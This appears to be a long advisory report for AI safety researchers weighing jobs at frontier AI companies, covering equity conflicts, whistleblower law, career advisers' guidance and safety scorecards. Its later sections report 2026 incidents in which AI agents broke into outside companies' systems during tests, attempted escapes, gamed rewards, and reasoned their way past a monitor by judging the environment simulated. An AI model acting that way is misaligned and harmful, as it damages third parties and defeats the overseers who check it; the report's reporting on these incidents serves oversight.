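|---|---|---|
| Shares she would have kept | $225,000 | $150,000 |
| Shares she would have donated | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Anthropic's match | $75,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | $375,000 | $750,000 |

The early employee has less of her own money at stake than the later one, but charities would lose four times as much. A promise to donate therefore weakens the selfish reason to stay but adds an unselfish one, which she may find harder to resist.

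When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a critic argued that someone who helps evaluate a model should not lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. An Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about his equity when he argued for things that would cost the company money. He suspected that his friends, his status and his wish not to offend people biased him more than the equity did. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

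Carlsmith considered several remedies, including having the company pay its safety staff the same total in cash, which would remove most of the conflict. If safety staff gave up their shares without extra cash in return, they would earn much less than capability researchers, and some good people would choose capability work. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value.

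Money can also free people to speak. Someone with savings can resign before finding another job, pay a lawyer or fund her own research. Owning equity may also help her inside the company, because colleagues are more likely to listen to a proposal that would make her poorer too. Outsiders are harder to convince, since many suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

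A stock-market listing makes it easier for staff to gain this kind of freedom by selling vested shares. Alphabet and Meta staff can already sell theirs on the market, and Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was preparing for a listing. Staff usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, but former employees can then sell without being invited to a tender offer. But once a company is listed, a remark about an unreleased model can move its share price, which gives the company's lawyers a new reason to control what staff say.

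### Carlsmith's terms

Carlsmith had written publicly about AI risk for years, so before joining Anthropic he settled what he could write. He needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications team informally updated on his writing about AI.

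These terms are unusually clear, and he used them in the post announcing his move, where he wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. But the terms still let the company control what he publishes about the subject he knows best. He would need approval to post about a flaw he had found in Claude's character, though not to criticise the company's policy on regulation. He accepted that confidential information, social pressure and lack of time would also restrict him, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

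He also had an established public reputation, which Anthropic wanted and many applicants lack. A new graduate may not get the same terms.

### What the law protects

US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal activity. According to BGR's *Whistleblowers Might Be The Best Way To Keep Us Safe From AI*, the Right to Warn signatories complained that this left out many of the risks they feared, which were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government.

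California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. A company may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

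The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes many serious warnings. It does not protect contractors, and probably does not protect capability researchers such as Coxon. It also does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. Korbak's job was the kind the law covers, but it probably would not have protected his conversations with METR, whatever he told them.

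Sarbanes-Oxley, a federal law passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report that shareholders are being misled. Now that Anthropic is listed, the law should cover an employee who believes the company has misled investors about a serious risk. It won't help if the company has described the risk accurately and continued anyway.

The AI Act extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of AI Act violations from August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, who can report directly to the authorities. It protects them if they go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report got no proper response. It does not cover reports of dangerous decisions that comply with EU law, and an employee in San Francisco may have trouble relying on it at all.

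A different law, the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, protects staff at Google DeepMind's London office. It covers workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The conditions for going to the press are strict, but a researcher in London who reports to an employer or the proper regulator may be better protected than a colleague doing the same work in California.

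The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would bring US law closer to this. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without their having to show that the company had broken a law. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It was still a proposal when they wrote in August, and Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so an applicant should check whether the amendment survived. The proposal would protect only reports to government bodies or people inside the company,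 so it would probably not cover a conversation with METR either.

A bipartisan draft in the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether it would remove the employee protections in California's SB 53 depends on the final wording.

### What the companies promise

The companies' own rules can go further than the law, though staff may find them harder to enforce.

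| Company | What it has published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a route to the board if the complaint is about the officer in charge | Concentrates on breaches of a policy the company can rewrite |
| OpenAI | A separate policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation | The 2026 dismissals left staff unsure what they may share |
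| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct, with a helpline and a ban on retaliation | Not written for catastrophic risk |
| Meta | Anonymous reports of breaches of its AI framework | Reports go to the executive who approves releases, among others |
| xAI | A statement that staff can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | Says little about dangers that are serious but not imminent |

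OpenAI's policy is among the most detailed, yet OpenAI also has the most publicly known disputes with safety staff. It may treat them worse than its competitors do, or its staff may be more willing to complain in public. A company where nobody has complained publicly could have contented staff, a very small safety team, or agreements that staff aren't allowed to mention.

None of these policies clearly gives a safety researcher the right to discuss unreleased models with an outside evaluator without permission. After what happened to Korbak, she would be wise to get that permission in writing.

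## How career advisers' guidance has changed

A researcher with offers from several companies can get outside advice from 80,000 Hours, which has published a guide to the choice since June 2023. The guide's overall recommendation has always been "it's complicated", but 80,000 Hours made one major revision to its advice about particular companies and jobs, in August 2024.

### The guide since 2023

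The first version of 80,000 Hours' guidance, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and did not rank them. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted had strong opinions about which was best, but they disagreed substantially. A reader asked for more opinionated guidance because the choice of company seemed important. The guide's author replied that he had no confident view but agreed that one would be useful.

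In 2023, 80,000 Hours grouped Meta with Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It thought all five were worth considering because they needed more people who cared about safety. But it guessed that they were worse choices for most readers because they had no teams working on existential safety.

80,000 Hours began revising the guide in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about these companies. The new version set Meta apart from the other leading developers and listed concerns about OpenAI, including Sam Altman's dismissal and return, and the computing power that the superalignment team never got. 80,000 Hours still did not rank the companies itself, but it referred readers to AI Lab Watch, which at the time scored Anthropic highest, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind. A reader could therefore come away worried about OpenAI but believing that it was safer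 than Google DeepMind.

The advice about jobs outside safety changed more. In 2023, 80,000 Hours warned against certain positions, such as work on making the training of very large models more efficient, but thought that many capability jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. A year later it advised people to avoid most jobs outside safety, including design and human resources, unless they had great trust in the company. It also stopped listing the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage.

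| | June 2023 | August 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One of five large technology companies, probably a worse choice for most readers | Set apart for not addressing catastrophic risk | Unchanged |
| Specific concerns about OpenAI | None | Altman's dismissal, computing power, exit agreements | The same, plus the fight over nonprofit control |
| Jobs outside safety | Avoid some | Avoid most | Unchanged |

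The September 2026 copy still describes the industry "as of summer 2024". It names Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he has left, and it doesn't mention Meta's safety framework or Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. 80,000 Hours had, however, added links to Carlsmith's post and *Ten people on the inside*, and changed the name of its largest funder to Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy adopted that name in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, so 80,000 Hours edited the page that month or later without updating its account of the companies.

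### The surveys behind the guide

80,000 Hours based the first guide partly on a survey about whether people who want to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. It asked the 22 people it considered best informed, and 11 replied. *Anonymous advice* contains their answers. One respondent thought the considerations for and against taking such jobs were about equally strong. Another wrote that there was currently no plan for "not having AGI destroy the world". 80,000 Hours chose people with a range of views, so the answers can't show how common each view is among experts.

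One respondent argued that a single person adds very little to capability research. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. But a safety-minded person could learn a lot and perhaps gain influence over how companies make decisions. The respondent also thought that bringing transformative AI slightly closer did little harm to safety at that stage.

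However, a small share of a large harm can still be serious. Suppose the whole field's capability work raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points (an invented figure). A 1/6,000 share of that is about 17 in a million, slightly more than the 15 in a million that the safety hire in the earlier example removed. 80,000 Hours is wary of the respondent's argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely.

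By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had carried out two follow-up surveys, which the guide cites without giving numbers or results. The published survey covered kinds of work, not employers, so as far as readers can check, the comparison of companies rests on public events and 80,000 Hours' own judgement.

### The dispute over OpenAI's listings

80,000 Hours also runs a job board. In mid-2024, a critic asked it to remove OpenAI from the board, accusing the company of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to prioritise meaningful safety work. The critic also favoured removing Anthropic, but thought the case was less clear.

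The job board's manager was no longer confident that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and agreed that the company had been manipulative. The manager still kept OpenAI on the board, explaining that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work after the previous month's news. The manager thought security jobs were worthwhile even if OpenAI was reckless.

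Critics replied that readers would see a listing as an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intended. An earlier Twitter poll of people in effective altruism gives them some support. 80,000 Hours draws many of its readers from this movement, which is concerned with doing the most good. Of 140 respondents, 55% had not known that the job board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build skills, and thought this was important. The board attached a note linking to the guide to its OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic entries, but some critics wanted a much stronger warning, and one suggested replacing OpenAI's name with "Harmful frontier AI Lab".

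Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety jobs involved real safety work. One critic was 55% confident that a job OpenAI advertised as safety work had much to do with existential safety, and 25% confident that it would do more good than harm. A defender answered that people who joined OpenAI to do alignment research had mostly not ended up doing product work against their will. The defender also thought it reasonable to call a job safety research if it produced published safety methods, even if OpenAI never used them.

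The critic's 25% estimate isn't enough to decide whether to list the job. At those odds, the job would still be worth taking if it did more than three times as much good when it went well as harm when it went badly. Applicants who could tell in advance whether a job would be harmful could also turn it down. Another participant doubted that people can judge this once they are inside, and described a friend who had left OpenAI convinced they had done good alignment work. A few months later, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed.

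The complaint about missing warnings had been made before, about both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a message its author had sent to 80,000 Hours staff nine months earlier, objecting that the job board listed jobs at the two companies under AI safety without warning applicants about the companies' part in the race.

### What the board lists now

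At some point between late August and mid-November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. It labelled all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". 80,000 Hours seems to have slightly relaxed its 2024 limits, which did not allow policy jobs at OpenAI. In September 2023, the person who ran the Twitter poll considered the job board's problems mostly fixed, but in August 2026 they wrote that the board was misleading again.

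The board had no entry for Meta or xAI. This fits 80,000 Hours' preference for companies that acknowledge the risk, but it may also be that neither company had a suitable opening. Either way, the board points users to companies that already have larger safety teams, so anyone who accepts the argument for joining a neglected company has to find the job herself.

The board is also sending more experienced people towards AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager described an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years. Two months later, the guide to AI companies still suggested that these companies might build very powerful AI "in the next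 few decades". Its description of the companies was two years out of date, and a doctor or economist who changed careers because of the July announcement would have found no newer one there.

In August 2026, another adviser, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, listed a job at the OpenAI Foundation as having "direct high impact". The job involved strengthening work on model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Because it was at the nonprofit, the listing doesn't show what the board's staff thought of working at the company.

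### Advice after the departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought the question to many more people. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). A month later, Chan reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Some of the most direct advice that autumn came from individuals, who disagreed about whether people should work at these companies at all.

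Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. He was about to join the outside evaluator METR. If he is right, choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI matters less than whether one works for a frontier company or helps hold all of them to account.

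Halberstadt (2026) argued on November 24 in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing these jobs achieves nothing. In his view, an equally talented engineer will take the post, so the company won't slow down. But that engineer may not care about extinction, and will be more likely to fix whatever delays the current model's release than to study methods that might work on much stronger models. A worried employee can choose better projects, influence decisions and, if necessary, resign in protest. Halberstadt recommends that people publish their red lines before starting, so that their friends can hold them to those commitments. He admits he has no clear answer to why the same reasoning wouldn't also justify capability research.

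A commenter pointed out that if equally good people would fill these posts, worried researchers would be free to work elsewhere. The commenter doubted that such people would fill them, because some alignment jobs at leading companies seem to go unfilled or to weaker candidates. But the commenter also thought that METR and Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, probably reduce risk more per person than most company alignment teams, and that both are short of good people too.

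Halberstadt replied that he was addressing people whose alternative was a job outside AI safety, as his was ordinary software engineering. He said that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it. With that limit, his advice is compatible with Benton's decision, but it is little help to a researcher who could work at either METR or Anthropic.

The next day, 80,000 Hours published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), which suggests ways for people who can't work on AI full time to put pressure on politicians. Wiblin thinks the general public together could have an enormous effect, probably larger than the AI companies'.

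### Who pays the advisers

Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is connected to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it made four grants to 80,000 Hours between October 2023 and 2025, totaling almost $16 million.

80,000 Hours disclosed the funding in 2023. In 2024 it added the marriage and Amodei's equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the disclosure is in a footnote attached to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles, well away from the comparison of companies. The September 2026 copy doesn't mention his job at Anthropic. The guide also thanks Rohin Shah and Zach Stein-Perlman for feedback, without mentioning that Shah works at Google DeepMind or that Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch.

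These connections don't prove bias. The 2024 guide described OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements but left out Anthropic's milder ones, which one of Anthropic's founders had acknowledged a month earlier. An adviser could have omitted these out of favouritism towards Anthropic or because there was room for only the worst case.

The financial connection could become closer. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving is looking for outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and many Anthropic employees plan to give away large sums. If those employees give through Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' income could depend partly on the value of Anthropic's shares. People also move between these organisations. When Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, he showed his post about the move to communications staff at both before publishing it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism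 is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement as a whole has grown too close to AI companies.

### Whether the advice came in time

80,000 Hours seems to have revised its guide in 2024 mainly because of new evidence about OpenAI, since it cited the past year's events. Better alternatives also played a part. It added a section on other places to work, including government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, and noted that there were many more such options than before. Public pressure had less effect on the OpenAI job listings, because 80,000 Hours had narrowed them before the critic demanded their removal, and it continued to list jobs at the company afterwards. Pressure may have worked better in 2023, when 80,000 Hours made the changes to its job board that largely satisfied the poll's organiser.

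The revised guide's list of concerns appeared in August 2024, too late for people who had joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023, as the team no longer existed. 80,000 Hours could hardly have warned them that OpenAI would break its promise of computing power, or about exit agreements that former staff were not allowed to mention. But the board's dismissal of Altman was public in November 2023, and a copy of the guide from May 2024 still called OpenAI reasonably inclined towards safety.

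The general advice in 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide has held up better than its view of OpenAI, which was too optimistic. The guide recommended saving enough to live on for six to twelve months, and told people not to take jobs at AI companies unless they were prepared to leave. This advice would have helped a member of OpenAI's superalignment team who wanted to quit in May 2024.

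## How to assess a company's safety culture before accepting a job

Published advice about these companies can be two years out of date, so an applicant has to check for herself. The obvious way is to ask the people she would work with. Most of them will answer honestly, but she could still come away with too good an impression.

### Why interviews mislead

People who lose faith in a company's leaders tend to leave, so the staff who remain trust the leaders more than a typical hire does. Suppose a company hired 100 safety researchers and half of them came to distrust its leaders. If 40 of the 50 doubters and 10 of the others have left, 80% of the remaining team trusts the leaders. Former staff are just as unrepresentative in the other direction, since 80% of them are doubters. The company, which wants to fill the post, also chooses which employees an applicant meets.

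Another weakness of statements about safety is that a careless company can make them as easily as a careful one. Suppose the applicant initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones tell applicants that safety comes first, hearing this should raise her estimate that the company is careful only from 50% to 53%. If 40% of careful companies but only 5% of careless ones would let outsiders publish an unflattering report about them, seeing such a report should raise her estimate from 50% to 89%. These percentages are made up, but they show why she should look for things that a careless company would be reluctant to do.

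### What is hard to fake

| Evidence, hardest to fake first | What faking it would cost |
|---|---|
| Time or money given up for safety, in a way outsiders can check | The same sacrifice a careful company makes |
| A report by outsiders who had inside access | Control over what the public learns |
| Bad news the company discloses before anyone else finds it | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits |
| Detailed rules that say who decides | Some freedom, until the company rewrites them |
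| A signed pledge | Very little |
| Speeches and interview answers | Nothing |

The value of an outsider's report depends heavily on who had final say over the text. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, it could at least tell readers whether its conclusions depended on anything Anthropic had redacted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with a veto can allow favorable reviews and block critical ones, so one published review is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers also relied only on the report, and they expect METR's later reviews to have different terms.

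### What the scorecards measure

Public scorecards collect much of this evidence in one place. The most thorough is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

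For the *AI Safety Index* (2025), staff at the Future of Life Institute gather public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know about. They grade against a fixed standard, and each decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domains into an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and zero is an F. The table compares this edition with the winter one.

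| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer | Governance and accountability, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | C- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

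OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score dropped by only 0.03, and one passage in the summer report still gives it a C+. xAI fell much further. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so some of xAI's drop may simply reflect its failure to respond.

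An applicant who cares about catastrophic risk shouldn't rely on the overall grade, because a third of it comes from current harms and information sharing. Those domains include watermarks, user privacy and whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Averaging only the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety gives Anthropic about 2.1 and OpenAI about 2.0, so Anthropic's lead comes mostly from the other three domains. Its lead in governance still matters to an employee, since that domain covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.

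The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the public knew about any of that summer's security incidents. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is what an applicant wants to know about. Openness can also count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its internal use of new models. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute told it to evaluate earlier, though the other companies may do no better.

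The other well-known scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is one person's work. Stein-Perlman (2025) lists actions that companies could take and scores each company on them as a percentage. The order depends heavily on the category. In a July 2025 copy, Google DeepMind led on planning for dangerous capabilities with 26%, against 14% for Anthropic and zero for OpenAI, Meta and xAI. On sharing information about risks, Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta zero. When he launched this version, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman said he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. He last updated the site in September 2025, but it is still useful as a collection of information because an applicant can turn his list of actions into questions.

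Scorecards that measure only transparency are less useful for assessing safety culture. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers that publish model weights scored higher in every domain than the eight that don't, even though anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights.

### How four companies handled their break-ins

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each entered outside computer systems during tests. These incidents give applicants a rare chance to compare how several companies respond to similar embarrassments.

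OpenAI could hardly have kept its incident secret. Its agents spent four and a half days in Hugging Face's systems and set off security alarms, and Hugging Face staff later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, then let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26 and covers what the agents did between June 26 and July 13. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

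That was quick, but six days isn't long. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. One reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of US air-crash investigators. OpenAI has since dismissed two employees who worked on the investigation, but it denies that safety concerns were the reason.

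Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs for incidents two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff found three break-ins within a day, began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. This makes its disclosure better evidence of safety culture than OpenAI's. But the earliest break-in happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months.

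Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too favorable to the company. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. It admitted relying too heavily on what the models said they believed.

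Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while assembling transcripts for METR, so the outside review was useful before it had started. Anthropic published the transcript that worried it most and reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed that incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

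Gemini broke into other companies' systems during security tests in May, and the public learned of it in September from The Wall Street Journal. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google then confirmed the story. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google "kept it quiet for months". The security firm Irregular had run the tests, as it had for Anthropic. On July 30, Anthropic publicly named Irregular and urged other companies to review their own tests, so Google had a strong reason to check its tests about seven weeks before the story came out. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) points out that, by the time the story came out, Google was one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Gemini reportedly retrieved no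 information from the systems it entered, which makes the harm smaller but would also have made the incident easier to admit.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, a case that CNN covered. An applicant can learn little about Meta's safety culture from the confirmation alone, so she should ask who investigated and what they found.

| Company | How the public found out | Outside investigation | What changed |
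|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The victim noticed, and OpenAI disclosed its part | Three people for six days, report published | Some training paused, monitoring extended |
| Anthropic | Its own search | METR, eight weeks at first | Some training paused, escape attempts blocked, new rules for testing partners |
| Google | A newspaper, four months later | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Confirmed in August | Unclear | Unclear |

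Anthropic gave the most detail about its changes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep models with reduced safeguards off the internet by default. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test, because a false claim about a test had given Claude a reason to doubt that what it saw was real.

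Google ranks below OpenAI and Anthropic on safety culture, but having no known incidents doesn't automatically put a company first. Anthropic's three break-ins went undiscovered until someone looked for them, so an applicant to xAI should ask whether anyone there has looked for similar incidents.

### The Paris Call

Signing a public safety pledge is weak evidence of a company's safety culture. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

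The promise to share alerts is more useful because people will be able to check it after the next break-in. So far, signing has required almost nothing of the companies. Google hasn't signed, which counts slightly against it given how its own incident became public, but it is also helping to set up an industry standards body that would require more of Google than the Paris Call would.

### What to ask

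Questions about facts work better than questions about attitudes, because a loyal employee and a disappointed one should give the same answer to "How long did the last paper wait for approval?" The applicant can ask her future manager and at least two people who have left the team the questions below.

| Subject | Question | Answer that should count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How much did the team request last quarter, and how much did it get? | A promise about the future with no figure for past use |
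| Release authority | Who can delay a release, and who can overrule that person? | Nobody knows, or only the person responsible for launching on time can delay it |
| Publication | What was the last result the company held back, and why? | It held back a result because it was embarrassing, or nobody can explain the rules |
| Reassignment | Of the people who joined the team two years ago, how many still do safety work? | Most now work on products, and managers moved them |
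| Changed decisions | When did safety work last change a decision, and what did that cost? | No example from the past year, or only examples that also helped sales |

Some answers will be confidential, but a manager who can't reveal how many chips his team has could still say whether it got most of what it requested. If he declines all five questions, that should count against the company too. Former staff may also be bound by agreements they can't mention, so an unhelpful answer from them is weaker evidence against the company. The most useful former staff to ask are those who left for ordinary reasons, such as a move to another city, because they are less likely to be loyal or bitter.

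A good answer to the last question includes a date, a reason and what the company gave up. Anthropic has published two examples. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model that had started gaming its rewards. In April it froze its training tasks for about a month while staff repaired them, and staff flagged more than 10% as faulty. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about bad tasks. A manager who volunteers a failure like that deserves more trust than one who reports only successes.

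### Deciding in advance when to leave

Even good answers to a candidate's questions can stop being true after a reorganisation, so she should decide before she joins what would make her leave. Later, friends at the company, unvested shares and a half-finished project will make it easier to excuse another disappointment.

A candidate's conditions for quitting should describe events, not breaches of company policy. Someone who joined Anthropic intending to quit if it broke its promise to pause would have had no clear reason to leave in February 2026, because the company withdrew the promise instead of breaking it. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments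 had replaced it with anything durable.

She might, for example, decide to leave if:

- the company releases a model over the written objections of the people who tested it, and hides those objections from the public;
- her team gets less than half the computing power her manager described, for two quarters in a row;
- she spends more than three months of any year on work whose main purpose isn't safety;
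- a manager tells her not to report a serious danger to a regulator.

She can also keep a record of what happens to her proposals. In the earlier example, a safety job was worth 15 in a million, assuming the company acts on half of them. If it has acted on only one of her 12 proposals after a year, the rate looks closer to 8%, and the direct value of her job falls to about 2.5 in a million. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because a company with a 50% chance of accepting each proposal would accept at most one of 12 only about 0.3% of the time. But she should consider whether she asked for unusually large sacrifices, and whether the company has accepted more of her colleagues' proposals.

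When one of her conditions comes true, she could raise the problem, give the company a month to fix it, and leave if it doesn't. If she publishes her conditions, as Halberstadt recommends, she could also set a date to review them with friends, preferably just after some of her shares vest, so that she isn't tempted to stay a few more weeks for the money. She may want to show her future manager the condition about computing power. If he thinks the figure is realistic, he can put it in writing before she accepts.
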